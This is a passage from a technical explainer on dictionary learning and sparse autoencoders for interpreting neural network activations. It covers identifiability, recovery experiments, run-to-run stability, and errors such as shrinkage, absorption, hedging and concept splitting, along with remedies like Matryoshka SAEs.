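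McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of their SAEs to minimise both the reconstruction error and the difference between the language model's predictions with the original activation and with the reconstruction. This favours concepts that affect predictions over those that only help to rebuild the activation. The same training can be used with any encoder that gradients can pass through, including an iterative one.

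## Learning the concept directions from activations

Every method so far assumes a known dictionary. For a real network, the analyst has to estimate it from activations alone, without knowing the true codes. *Dictionary learning* estimates the directions and the codes together.

### Alternating between codes and directions

For N activations y₁, …, y_N, the classical version minimises

Σₜ (½‖yₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ‖zₜ‖₁), with ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ 1 for every i.

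It starts from a rough guess, often random directions, and repeats two steps:

1. Keep D fixed and solve for the code of each activation, for example with FISTA.
2. Keep the codes fixed and change D to reduce the squared error.

The second step is easiest to follow for one direction at a time. Let rₜ be the part of activation t that the other concepts leave unexplained, and let zᵢₜ be the strength of concept i there. Ignoring the limit on length, the best new direction is

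dᵢ = Σₜ zᵢₜrₜ / Σₜ zᵢₜ².

Activations in which a concept is strong count the most when its direction is updated. If some cats are wrongly coded as dogs, the new "dog" direction contains some "cat", and the next round of codes contains more of these errors. Updating the codes and updating the directions are each convex problems, and neither update can increase the objective. But the joint problem is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting directions.

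As in an SAE, the length of each direction is limited because longer directions and smaller strengths would otherwise lower the penalty without making the codes sparser. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction instead works equally well. The best solutions are then the same up to scaling.

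A sparse autoencoder learns the same kind of dictionary, but an encoder computes its codes, and gradient descent trains the encoder and the directions together.

### When the activations determine the dictionary

Sparse activations can determine the dictionary if the concepts occur in enough different combinations. The order of the columns is still arbitrary, and so are their signs if strengths can be negative.

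Suppose every input has two active concepts, there is no noise, and the layer has at least three dimensions. Activations with "dog" and "grass" lie in one plane, and activations with "dog" and "snow" lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which gives the direction for "dog". If dogs appeared only on grass, only the first plane would contain the "dog" direction, and many pairs of directions would span that plane equally well.

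Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn this idea into conditions under which two separately trained SAEs must nearly agree:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- For any two inputs, the directions active on either of them are well conditioned as a set. This is a restricted isometry condition that covers only the sets that occur in the data.
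- For any two concepts i and j, some pairs of inputs share only concept i, and in other pairs one input has i, the other has j, and they share nothing.
- The strengths vary freely enough that they do not stay in fixed proportions.

The dictionaries and the codes then match, up to order and sign, with an error that goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The condition on the directions is needed for the codes to match. Nelson and colleagues also prove that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different concepts, so matching dictionaries do not guarantee matching codes.

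Some real concepts never occur in enough combinations. For example, every collie is a dog, so "collie" is never active without "dog". Dorrell proves that an L1-optimal dictionary never contains a concept that is active only when another is, even if the network has a separate direction for each. Making the dictionary larger does not lead to a final list of concepts, because in the limit of a very wide dictionary, each distinct direction in the data gets its own column.

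### Why good reconstruction is not enough

As Shi and colleagues note, accurate reconstruction alone cannot single out the right directions. Take two perpendicular concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE that uses three directions for both encoding and decoding:

(0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

When only the first concept is active, with strength 1, the readings are 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. The ReLU sets the negative reading to zero, and the other two learned concepts, scaled by their readings, add up to (1, 0). The SAE reconstructs every nonnegative combination of the two concepts exactly, yet each of its directions is at least 45 degrees from both of them. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions, because they need only one active concept for this input instead of two. A TopK SAE with k = 2 allows two active concepts, so its training would not favour the true directions.

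In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove a general result for SAEs without a sparsity penalty. When concepts rarely occur together, the training loss is approximately a sum with one term per concept, each measuring the SAE's error in reconstructing that concept's direction on its own. This approximate loss is zero when every reconstruction is exact. If the SAE has more learned concepts than there are true ones, many solutions reach zero loss, and some of them contain none of the true directions.

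Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a case in which the answer is unique. They also leave out the penalty, and their encoder uses the transpose of the decoder's matrix. If concepts are so rare that two are almost never active at once, and no two directions have a positive cosine, the true dictionary minimises the loss. It is the only minimiser if the SAE learns exactly as many concepts as there are true ones. Analysts do not know that number and usually choose a large dictionary to be safe, but Tang and colleagues' other solutions appear when the dictionary is large.

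When sparsity is less extreme, the learned directions can be right while the codes are wrong. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The second and third concepts mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the first concept look strongest although it was the weakest. The reconstruction is still exact because the error in the code, (0, 0.8, 0.8), lies in the null space of the dictionary. No other decoder could recover this code from the activation either.

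Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in the loss to activation dimensions that mix many concepts. In their experiments, this made the learned concepts more interpretable. The reweighted loss cannot detect an error like the one above, because the reconstruction error there is zero in every dimension.

### Solutions where training gets stuck

Training may also fail to reach the minimum. Tang and colleagues show that the loss is *piecewise biconvex*. As long as each learned concept keeps responding to the same true concepts, the approximate loss is convex in the decoder with the encoder fixed, and convex in the encoder with the decoder fixed. This allows solutions where changing either matrix alone cannot lower the loss.

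Their smallest example has two perpendicular concepts and an SAE with two learned concepts, only the stronger of which can be active at a time. The first learned concept responds equally to both true concepts and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5). The second is never active. The approximate loss is 1, and no single direction can do better, since one direction cannot reproduce two perpendicular ones. The second learned concept could bring the loss to zero, but it receives no training signal while inactive.

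A common remedy is to reset learned concepts that never activate so that they point towards poorly reconstructed activations. Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 learned concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resetting the inactive concepts after 5,000 of 30,000 training steps gave a lower final loss than standard training. The model's true concepts are unknown, so this result does not show that the learned directions were closer to them.

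### A test with unseen combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested directly whether learned dictionaries recover known concepts. They generated noise-free activations from random directions, with strengths between 0 and 1. Whenever concept 1 was active during training, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list. In the test, the concepts active alongside concept 1 came only from the second half. These had all appeared in training, but never with concept 1, so a method that recognised concept 1 partly by the concepts that usually appeared with it would fail.

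The recovery score was the average correlation between each concept's true strength and its matched estimate. The researchers also trained a classifier on the codes to predict whether concept 1's strength was above 0.5.

With the true dictionary, FISTA's recovery score was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on unseen ones at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. On the unseen combinations, the classifier was right about 97% of the time. The activations therefore contained enough information to recover the concepts, even in new combinations. FISTA uses only the activation and the dictionary, so it cannot overfit to the training combinations.

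The results were much worse when the methods had to learn the dictionary. The alternating method with FISTA codes, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues call DL-FISTA, worked well with up to 500 concepts, where its accuracy on unseen combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With 10,000 concepts, its recovery score dropped to about 0.3. It did about equally badly on familiar and unseen combinations, which suggests that the dictionary was the problem. SAEs also had low recovery scores, but they did clearly worse on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

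Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that scalable dictionary learning is the key open problem, but the failure at 10,000 concepts in their tests may be largely due to a shortage of data. They kept the number of training activations at 5,000, with ten concepts active in each, so a concept appeared in about 100 activations when there were 500 concepts but in only five when there were 10,000. In a separate experiment with 100 concepts, DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the average number of appearances per concept rose from 10 to 100.

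This explanation fits the SAEs less well. In the same experiment with 100 concepts, the ReLU and TopK versions levelled off at scores of 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 training activations. JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Replacing the encoder

To find out which part of the SAEs caused the poor recovery, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs, the recovery score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, whether FISTA started from zero or from the encoder's code. DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, scored 0.75 to 0.95 except at the largest sizes.

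With 5,000 concepts, a better choice of penalty raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 in some cases, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary. With that many concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. Correcting their lengths made no difference.

This result is compatible with the amortisation gap theorem from the previous section. A one-pass encoder gets some codes wrong even with the true dictionary, but a better encoder cannot make up for wrong directions. In the colour example, suppose the learned dictionary is rotated by 30 degrees and only red is active, with strength 1.

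- An exact solver with the rotated dictionary returns (1.15, 0, 0.58). The reconstruction is perfect, but the code contains a large amount of blue.
- The one-pass encoder ReLU(Dᵀy), with the same dictionary, returns (0.87, 0, 0), which is much closer to the true code.

With the true dictionary, the exact solver is right, but the one-pass encoder makes mistakes on mixtures, as when it missed green in the earlier example. Errors can therefore come from either the dictionary or the encoder, and the effect of a better encoder depends on how good the dictionary already is.

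The TopK SAE shows this at small scale. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA using its dictionary scored about 0.87 on unseen combinations. But only about half of the concepts its own encoder activated were correct. With 5,000 concepts, about 3% of the activated concepts were correct, and the dictionary was also poor.

Nelson and colleagues tested a larger example, with 4,096 concepts in 768 dimensions and 40 active at a time. They trained on about 82 million artificial activations, so each concept appeared hundreds of thousands of times. SAEs that allowed negative strengths learned nearly the same directions in separate runs, with an average cosine of 0.94 after matching. However, their encoders often selected different concepts as active. The number of concepts active in both runs, divided by the number active in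 either, was only 0.49. Replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the same dictionaries, raised this overlap to 0.91. The encoder was therefore the main limit when there was enough data, whereas Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found the dictionary to be the problem at almost the same number of concepts.

A more powerful encoder can fit the concept combinations in its training data better without learning to separate the concepts in general. In a toy problem with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld one of the three pairs of concepts from training and gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. The SAE recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly but assigned activations from the withheld pair to one of the pairs it had seen.

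### The test on language models

The true dictionary of a language model is unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers could use the codes. They trained probes on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using eight text classification datasets that covered subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. Both learned dictionaries had 16,384 concepts.

| Input to the probe | Average accuracy |
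|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |

DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points, with three training runs per method. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21%. The Pythia dictionaries were learned from only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than SAEs normally use.

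These tests withheld no combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark for natural text withholds them, so their finding about unseen combinations remains untested in language models. The probes also do not test whether the directions are right. A probe can combine thousands of code entries, so it will do well if the codes preserve the relevant information, even if no single entry matches a concept. The results do show that sparse optimisation is practical with a dictionary of this size and loses little of the information the probes need.

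### How much dictionaries differ between runs

When the true concepts are unknown, an analyst can at least check whether two training runs learn the same concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Each SAE learned 32,768 concepts from one layer of Pythia-160M.

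They then paired the concepts in the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A concept counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the concepts were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 concepts on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

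After seven more runs on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unique however many runs were added. Many of these unmatched concepts had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

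Perhaps the network has far more concepts than an SAE can hold, and each run finds a different selection of real ones. That would explain why some concepts found in only one run are interpretable. But larger dictionaries would then cover more of the full set and should overlap more, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. Larger dictionaries may overlap less because they contain more rare concepts, which have too little data to determine their directions. The concepts that activated least often were indeed the least likely to recur across runs, and longer training increased the overlap.

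Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of the concepts closely matched those from the 500-million-token run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the larger run's at 5 million tokens, so stopping when reconstruction levels off would be far too early to get reproducible concepts.

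Some of the differences between runs may matter little. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues showing that the unstable concepts contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur between runs. Different runs would then find different axes within the same subspaces. This is less of a problem for reconstructing activations than for interpreting each axis as a concept.

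Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap on GPT-2 for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They recommend treating an SAE's concepts as one useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the network uses.

### Keeping directions close to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the dictionary more stable by restricting its directions. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, whereas the directions in an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so the method first groups them into 32,000 clusters and averages the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from its average.

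On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched directions in different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93 for the relaxed version. Both explained nearly the same share of the variance, 89.5% and 89.3%. Classical factorisation methods were about as stable as the relaxed version but explained at most 67% of the variance.

The cluster centres may explain some of this stability. They stay fixed during training, and in the published code each direction starts at one of them, so separate runs start from the same dictionary if they use the same centres. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about an earlier study that matched concepts across SAEs for different layers, which all started from the same random seed.

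Fel and colleagues also tested whether dictionaries could recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, passed them through the vision models and trained a dictionary on the activations, with one entry per type of object. On DINOv2, the best single entry for each object detected it with an average accuracy of 94% for the relaxed version and 81% for TopK. With 14 types of object, always answering "absent" would score 71%. This is better evidence than stability alone, but the datasets had at most 20 types of object and the activations had hundreds of dimensions, so the test did not involve superposition.

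A stable dictionary can also be badly conditioned. In the relaxed version, the two most similar directions had a cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. With directions this similar, small errors in an activation could shift estimated strength from one concept to the other, even if every run learned the same directions.

### Using known concepts as anchors

Labelled examples can rule out some of the wrong solutions. Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring*, which adds a penalty that pulls some of the SAE's directions towards known ones. They tested it on artificial data with 1,000 concepts in 768 dimensions, counting a concept as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the concept's direction. With anchoring, a TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the unanchored concepts, up from 84.9% without it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none either way.

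The measured gain was much larger on CLIP's vectors for photographs, where the average activation for each image class was used in place of the true direction. With 30 anchors, the average cosine between a class and its best-matching direction rose from 0.52 to 0.85 for TopK. This may overstate what the SAE learned, because CLIP's image vectors share a large common component, so the class averages probably resemble one another. A direction anchored to one class would then match many others, even if the SAE hadn't learned them.

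### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. The first keeps the k readings with the largest absolute values, so strengths can be negative and opposite concepts can share a direction. The second penalises overlap among directions likely to be active together, to bring the dictionary closer to the restricted isometry condition. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps similar to LISTA's.

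The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another, on the artificial data described above and on Pythia-160M. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity between matched directions in two runs. "Active concepts" is the overlap between the sets of concepts the two runs' encoders activate on the same input.

| SAE | Artificial: squared error | Artificial: directions | Artificial: active concepts | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active concepts |
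|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, separate runs of the full method agreed almost perfectly. Ordinary TopK was at a disadvantage on this data because the true strengths were negative half the time, so it needed two columns for each concept.

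On Pythia, negative strengths again made the runs more consistent, but the five-step encoder gave the least agreement between runs, despite having the lowest reconstruction error. The same happened on DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Noise, which the artificial activations lacked, could also contribute, because an encoder that fits real activations more closely may fit their noise differently in each run.

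## Errors that the sparsity penalty itself causes

A sparsity penalty reduces noise but adds bias, as a ridge penalty does. If the dictionary is known, the bias affects only the code, usually by making active concepts too weak. If the dictionary is learned under the same penalty, the concept directions become biased too, and an SAE can learn the wrong concepts even from unlimited noise-free data.

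### Shrinkage

Suppose one concept is active with strength 1 and there is no noise. The L1 problem is then to minimise

½(1 − z)² + λz,

and the minimum is at z = 1 − λ. Lowering z slightly from 1 barely changes the squared error, which is flat at its minimum, but saves λ for each unit of strength removed. Some shrinkage therefore always pays. The usual SAE loss omits the factor ½, so the loss of strength there is λ/2. In the example that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use to illustrate this, a penalty of 1 turns a strength of 1 into ½.

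With several active concepts, all with positive strengths, setting the derivatives to zero gives

ẑ = z_LS − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹**1**,

where A contains the active directions, z_LS is the least-squares code for them and **1** is a list of ones. If the directions are perpendicular, each strength falls by λ. In the two-concept example with cosine 0.96, each falls by λ/1.96. At λ = 0.1 this is 0.051, which accounts for the difference between the least-squares code (0.657, 0.357) and the L1 code (0.606, 0.306). With three or more overlapping directions, an individual strength can even rise. If one direction has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two perpendicular ones, its strength rises by 0.71λ while the other two fall by 1.43λ each. The total always falls.

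The penalty lowers the estimated strength of every active concept by an amount that does not depend on how strong the concept is, so the estimates for faint concepts shrink by the largest fraction. Keeping 32,768 inactive concepts at zero requires a penalty of about 4.6σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the concept directions are perpendicular, this penalty lowers each active concept's estimate by about 4.6σ, whereas noise alone would cause an error of only about σ.

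Multiplying all strengths by a constant after training only partly fixes the problem, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had also learned worse directions, which rescaling doesn't change. Their *gated* SAE uses one set of encoder readings to decide which concepts are active and a second set, with its own scale and offset, to estimate their strengths. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first set. The on-off decision passes no gradient back, so training penalises the positive part of the first readings. It also trains them to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This makes each training step take about 50% more computation.

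To allow for that, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more concepts. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and achieved similar reconstruction with about half as many active concepts. Because the two sets of readings share the same directions, the gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU. TopK also avoids penalizing strengths, because it limits only the number of active concepts.

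A hard cut-off also introduces bias near the threshold. If a concept has strength 0.3, the noise in its reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4, the encoder detects the concept only 16% of the time. When it does, the average estimate is 0.45, which is 50% above the true strength.

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can distort the learned concepts themselves, as well as their strengths. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an error called *absorption*, which occurs when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" implies "starts with S". The learned concept for "starts with S" stops responding to "short", and the learned concept for "short" supplies the missing contribution.

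Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, "starts with S" is active on 25% of inputs, and "short" is active on 5%, always together with "starts with S". All strengths are 1. Two dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly:

- The true dictionary has one direction for each concept. The word "short" needs both, so the average number of active concepts is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30, and the average L1 norm is the same.
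- The absorbing dictionary replaces the direction for "short" with the normalised sum of the two directions. The word "short" now needs only this direction, with strength 1.41. The encoder row for "starts with S" is the difference between the two original directions, so its reading on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0. The average number of active concepts falls to 0.25 and the average L1 norm to 0.27.

Every common sparsity penalty therefore favours the absorbing dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a continuous path from the non-absorbing dictionary to the absorbing one along which reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty falls steadily, so gradient descent meets no barrier. The example contains neither superposition nor noise. Chanin and colleagues found the same result when they trained an SAE on four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they were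 independent, but absorption appeared when one of them implied another.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. One learned concept detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A concept for that specific word activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, but it was about five times as strong as the "starts with S" concept usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Setting the "short" concept to zero lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other learned concept had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the concept's direction along the probe before running the test. This is good evidence for one case of absorption.

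Across hundreds of public SAEs, the measured absorption rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity, averaging about 0.35 in the worst ones. The exact rates are uncertain. Chanin and colleagues consider them underestimates because their measure misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several concepts. But the measure uses thresholds set by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false positive rate. It covers only spelling, and it stops working after layer 17 because the model has by then moved the letter information to another position in the text.

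Absorption is a problem for anyone who uses a single learned concept as a detector. The examples that activate the concept most strongly look right, so it is easy to miss the exceptions where it fails to activate.

Dorrell's earlier result shows that an L1-optimal dictionary never contains a concept active only when another is, which leaves absorption as one of the few options for such pairs. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found that none of 14 million pairs broke this rule on web text like the training data. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, because the penalty had arranged the concepts to suit the training text. For example, one learned concept responded to French loan words in English text, but on French Wikipedia it was active so widely that it was active whenever a particular grammatical concept was.

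### Splitting

A larger dictionary can remove the general concept altogether, which is called *splitting*. If the dictionary has room for separate directions for commas, full stops and question marks, each mark needs only one active concept, and a direction for "punctuation mark" is no longer needed. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate learned concepts for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a small l. They do not consider this harmful in itself, because both halves are easy to recognise and an analyst can combine them.

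Splitting may not reflect anything in the network. Shi and colleagues review a test by Makelov and colleagues that used data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. For penalties up to about 7, a random dictionary with 1,000 directions had a lower sum of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. With more directions, an SAE can place one close to each data point, even if the data have no finer categories.

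The sparsity penalty can also merge independent concepts into combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of 20 directions can describe any coloured shape using two active concepts. A dictionary of 100 combinations, such as "red triangle", needs only one. The L1 norm is also lower, by the triangle inequality, so the penalty favours the combinations. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that when researchers doubled the size of a dictionary, only a third of the concepts in the larger one were new. The rest resembled concepts in the smaller dictionary but gave sparser codes.

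### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller to avoid absorption and splitting causes a different error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few directions mixes correlated concepts together, an error the paper calls *hedging*. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty, but the penalty often fails to prevent it.

One of their examples has two perpendicular concepts and room for only one direction. The first concept is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with the second on 10%. The second never occurs alone. If the learned direction matches the first concept exactly, the average squared error is 0.1. Tilting it towards the second by a small angle θ (in radians) adds about 0.3θ² to the error from inputs with only the first concept and removes about 0.2θ from the error from inputs with both, so a small tilt lowers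 the total. The best direction is (0.96, 0.29), about 17 degrees from the first concept, with an error of 0.07.

A stronger L1 penalty does not fix this, because including the second concept in the learned direction does not make the learned concept active on more inputs. When the second concept sometimes occurred alone, a strong enough penalty did remove the mixing. When the two concepts occurred together less often than chance, the learned direction included a negative amount of the second, and the penalty again had no effect. When the concepts were independent, the direction was correct, but the learned baseline b included 0.2 times the second concept, equal to the fraction of inputs on which it occurred. The baseline accounts for a missing concept's average contribution, so the direction includes that concept only to the extent that it is more or less common than usual when the learned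 concept is active.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new directions to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old directions had been hedging, they should lose the part that the new ones now represent. The researchers measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 directions or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, the new direction responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old direction that changed most responded to the HTML attribute that links to them.

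Absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no single size avoids both. Shi and colleagues caution that a merged direction may not be an error. The network itself may store two correlated concepts along one direction, and an SAE that does the same would describe the network correctly.

### Too few or too many active concepts

Setting the number of active concepts too low or too high has a similar effect. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average and random correlations between them. They trained SAEs with the average number of active concepts fixed at 5, 11 or 18. The SAE set to 11 learned the true directions. With 5, every learned direction was a mixture, and with 18, some were mixtures but many were correct.

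Limiting the number of active concepts causes hedging even when the dictionary has a direction for each concept. If two correlated concepts are active but the code may contain only one, tilting that concept's direction towards the other's recovers part of what the code leaves out. The SAE restricted to 5 active concepts had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same restriction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the limit is below the true average number of active concepts, so training moves away from it. In a smaller test with five concepts, reducing the average from 2 to 1.8 was enough to cause this, even though training started from the true dictionary.

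A bad limit on active concepts changes the dictionary itself, and the damage can last after the limit is corrected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an average of 2 active concepts and gradually raised the average to 11, many directions stayed wrong. Starting at 20 and lowering the average to 11 gave the correct directions. This agrees with Smith's advice to start with more active concepts than an analyst wants to read. By contrast, with a fixed dictionary, an analyst can correct a ridge penalty that is too strong or too weak by solving again.

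The residual is also a worse guide here than it was for choosing a classical penalty. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, but when the SAEs have fewer active latents than there are active concepts, a wrong dictionary has a lower error than the correct one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the dictionary instead. Mixed directions share components, so the average absolute cosine between directions should be lowest near the right number of active concepts. In the artificial data it was lowest at 11. For dictionaries of 32,768 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the cosine rose sharply as the number of active concepts fell below about 200, and probes limited to a few learned concepts also worked best around 200. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active concepts. On Gemma the minimum was broad, so the researchers recommend the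 measure mainly for ruling out numbers that are far too low.

There may be no single right number of active concepts. At 750, some learned concepts in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each concept, did much better than TopK-style ones at such high numbers. The first-letter concepts in the absorption study were cleanest well below 200, at 25 to 50 active concepts in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. That study used different SAEs and tested a single narrow task. The figure of 200 is the better general guide for models of this size because it comes from over 100 probing tasks.

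### Fragmented concepts in images

The usual penalty also does not account for relations between activations. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes an activation for each. An SAE adds up the patches' penalties, which amounts to assuming that their codes are independent. In October 2026, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* showed that this assumption is false for vision models, where a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same image do.

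Suppose a staircase covers four patches in a row, and the dictionary has two directions that both fit it well. Using the first direction in all four patches gives an L1 norm of 4, and so does alternating between the two. The loss therefore does not favour the first solution, in which one learned concept covers the whole staircase, over the second, which splits the staircase between two concepts. The paper finds such fragments in trained SAEs, with holes in the middle of objects and different learned concepts for adjacent parts of the same region.

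Its remedy, Spatial-SAE, writes each patch's code as the sum of a smooth part s and a local part. For every pair of neighbouring patches i and j, it adds a penalty proportional to

‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖².

This is 0 for the consistent staircase and 2 for each of the three neighbouring pairs in the alternating staircase. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbours alone and represents the remainder with the local part, whose penalty encourages contrast instead. The dual-energy CT penalty used neighbouring pixels in the same way.

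The paper tested the method on artificial images with known concepts, in 300 settings for each type of SAE. Spatial-SAE detected the concepts more accurately in every setting for TopK and JumpReLU and in 85% of them for ReLU. Some of the gain came from the neighbour penalty itself, since adding it to an otherwise identical model raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points. On the vision model DINOv2, the best single TopK concept for each type of object or surface reached 65.4% of a linear probe's F1 score, up from 57.5%.

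Reconstruction got worse in every artificial setting except with JumpReLU, where it improved. On DINOv2, reconstruction lost mostly fine detail. The artificial images were also built from smooth and local parts, though not by the exact formula the method assumes. A penalty on differences almost guarantees smoother maps, so the improvement in detecting labelled objects is more informative. Even that test favours maps that fill whole regions, and the method might do worse on small objects or thin boundaries.

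### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy for absorption is the *Matryoshka SAE* of Bussmann and colleagues. It divides the dictionary into nested parts, such as the first 128 concepts, the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors of all the parts, so the first 128 concepts must reconstruct each activation as well as they can without the others.

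This discourages absorption. In the "short" example, suppose the first part contains only "starts with S". The first part then leaves a squared error of 1 if that concept stays active on "short", and 2 if it doesn't. On average, absorption adds 0.05 to the loss but reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.03λ, so it no longer lowers the total unless λ exceeds about 1.7.

Bussmann and colleagues found that, on artificial data with a tree of concepts, an ordinary SAE's general concepts stopped activating when their subtypes were active, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both levels with only small errors. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and did better at probing and at removing chosen concepts, but its reconstruction was slightly worse. Its results on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other SAEs' results got worse.

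But the first part of a nested SAE is a very narrow dictionary, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption subtracts the specific concept from the general concept's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general concept and three subtypes, giving the inner part's error a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. However, no single weight balances every pair of concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, with five nested parts, they weighted each part's error 0.75 times as much as the next larger part's. This did better than both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on probing, splitting and one test of removing concepts. A second removal test, meant to measure the same ability, favoured higher weights, and they could not explain why.

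Shi and colleagues point out that nesting also imposes a hierarchy without showing that the network uses one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, even with nesting, the most useful concepts can differ between training runs and between sparsity levels.

### Signed codes and group penalties

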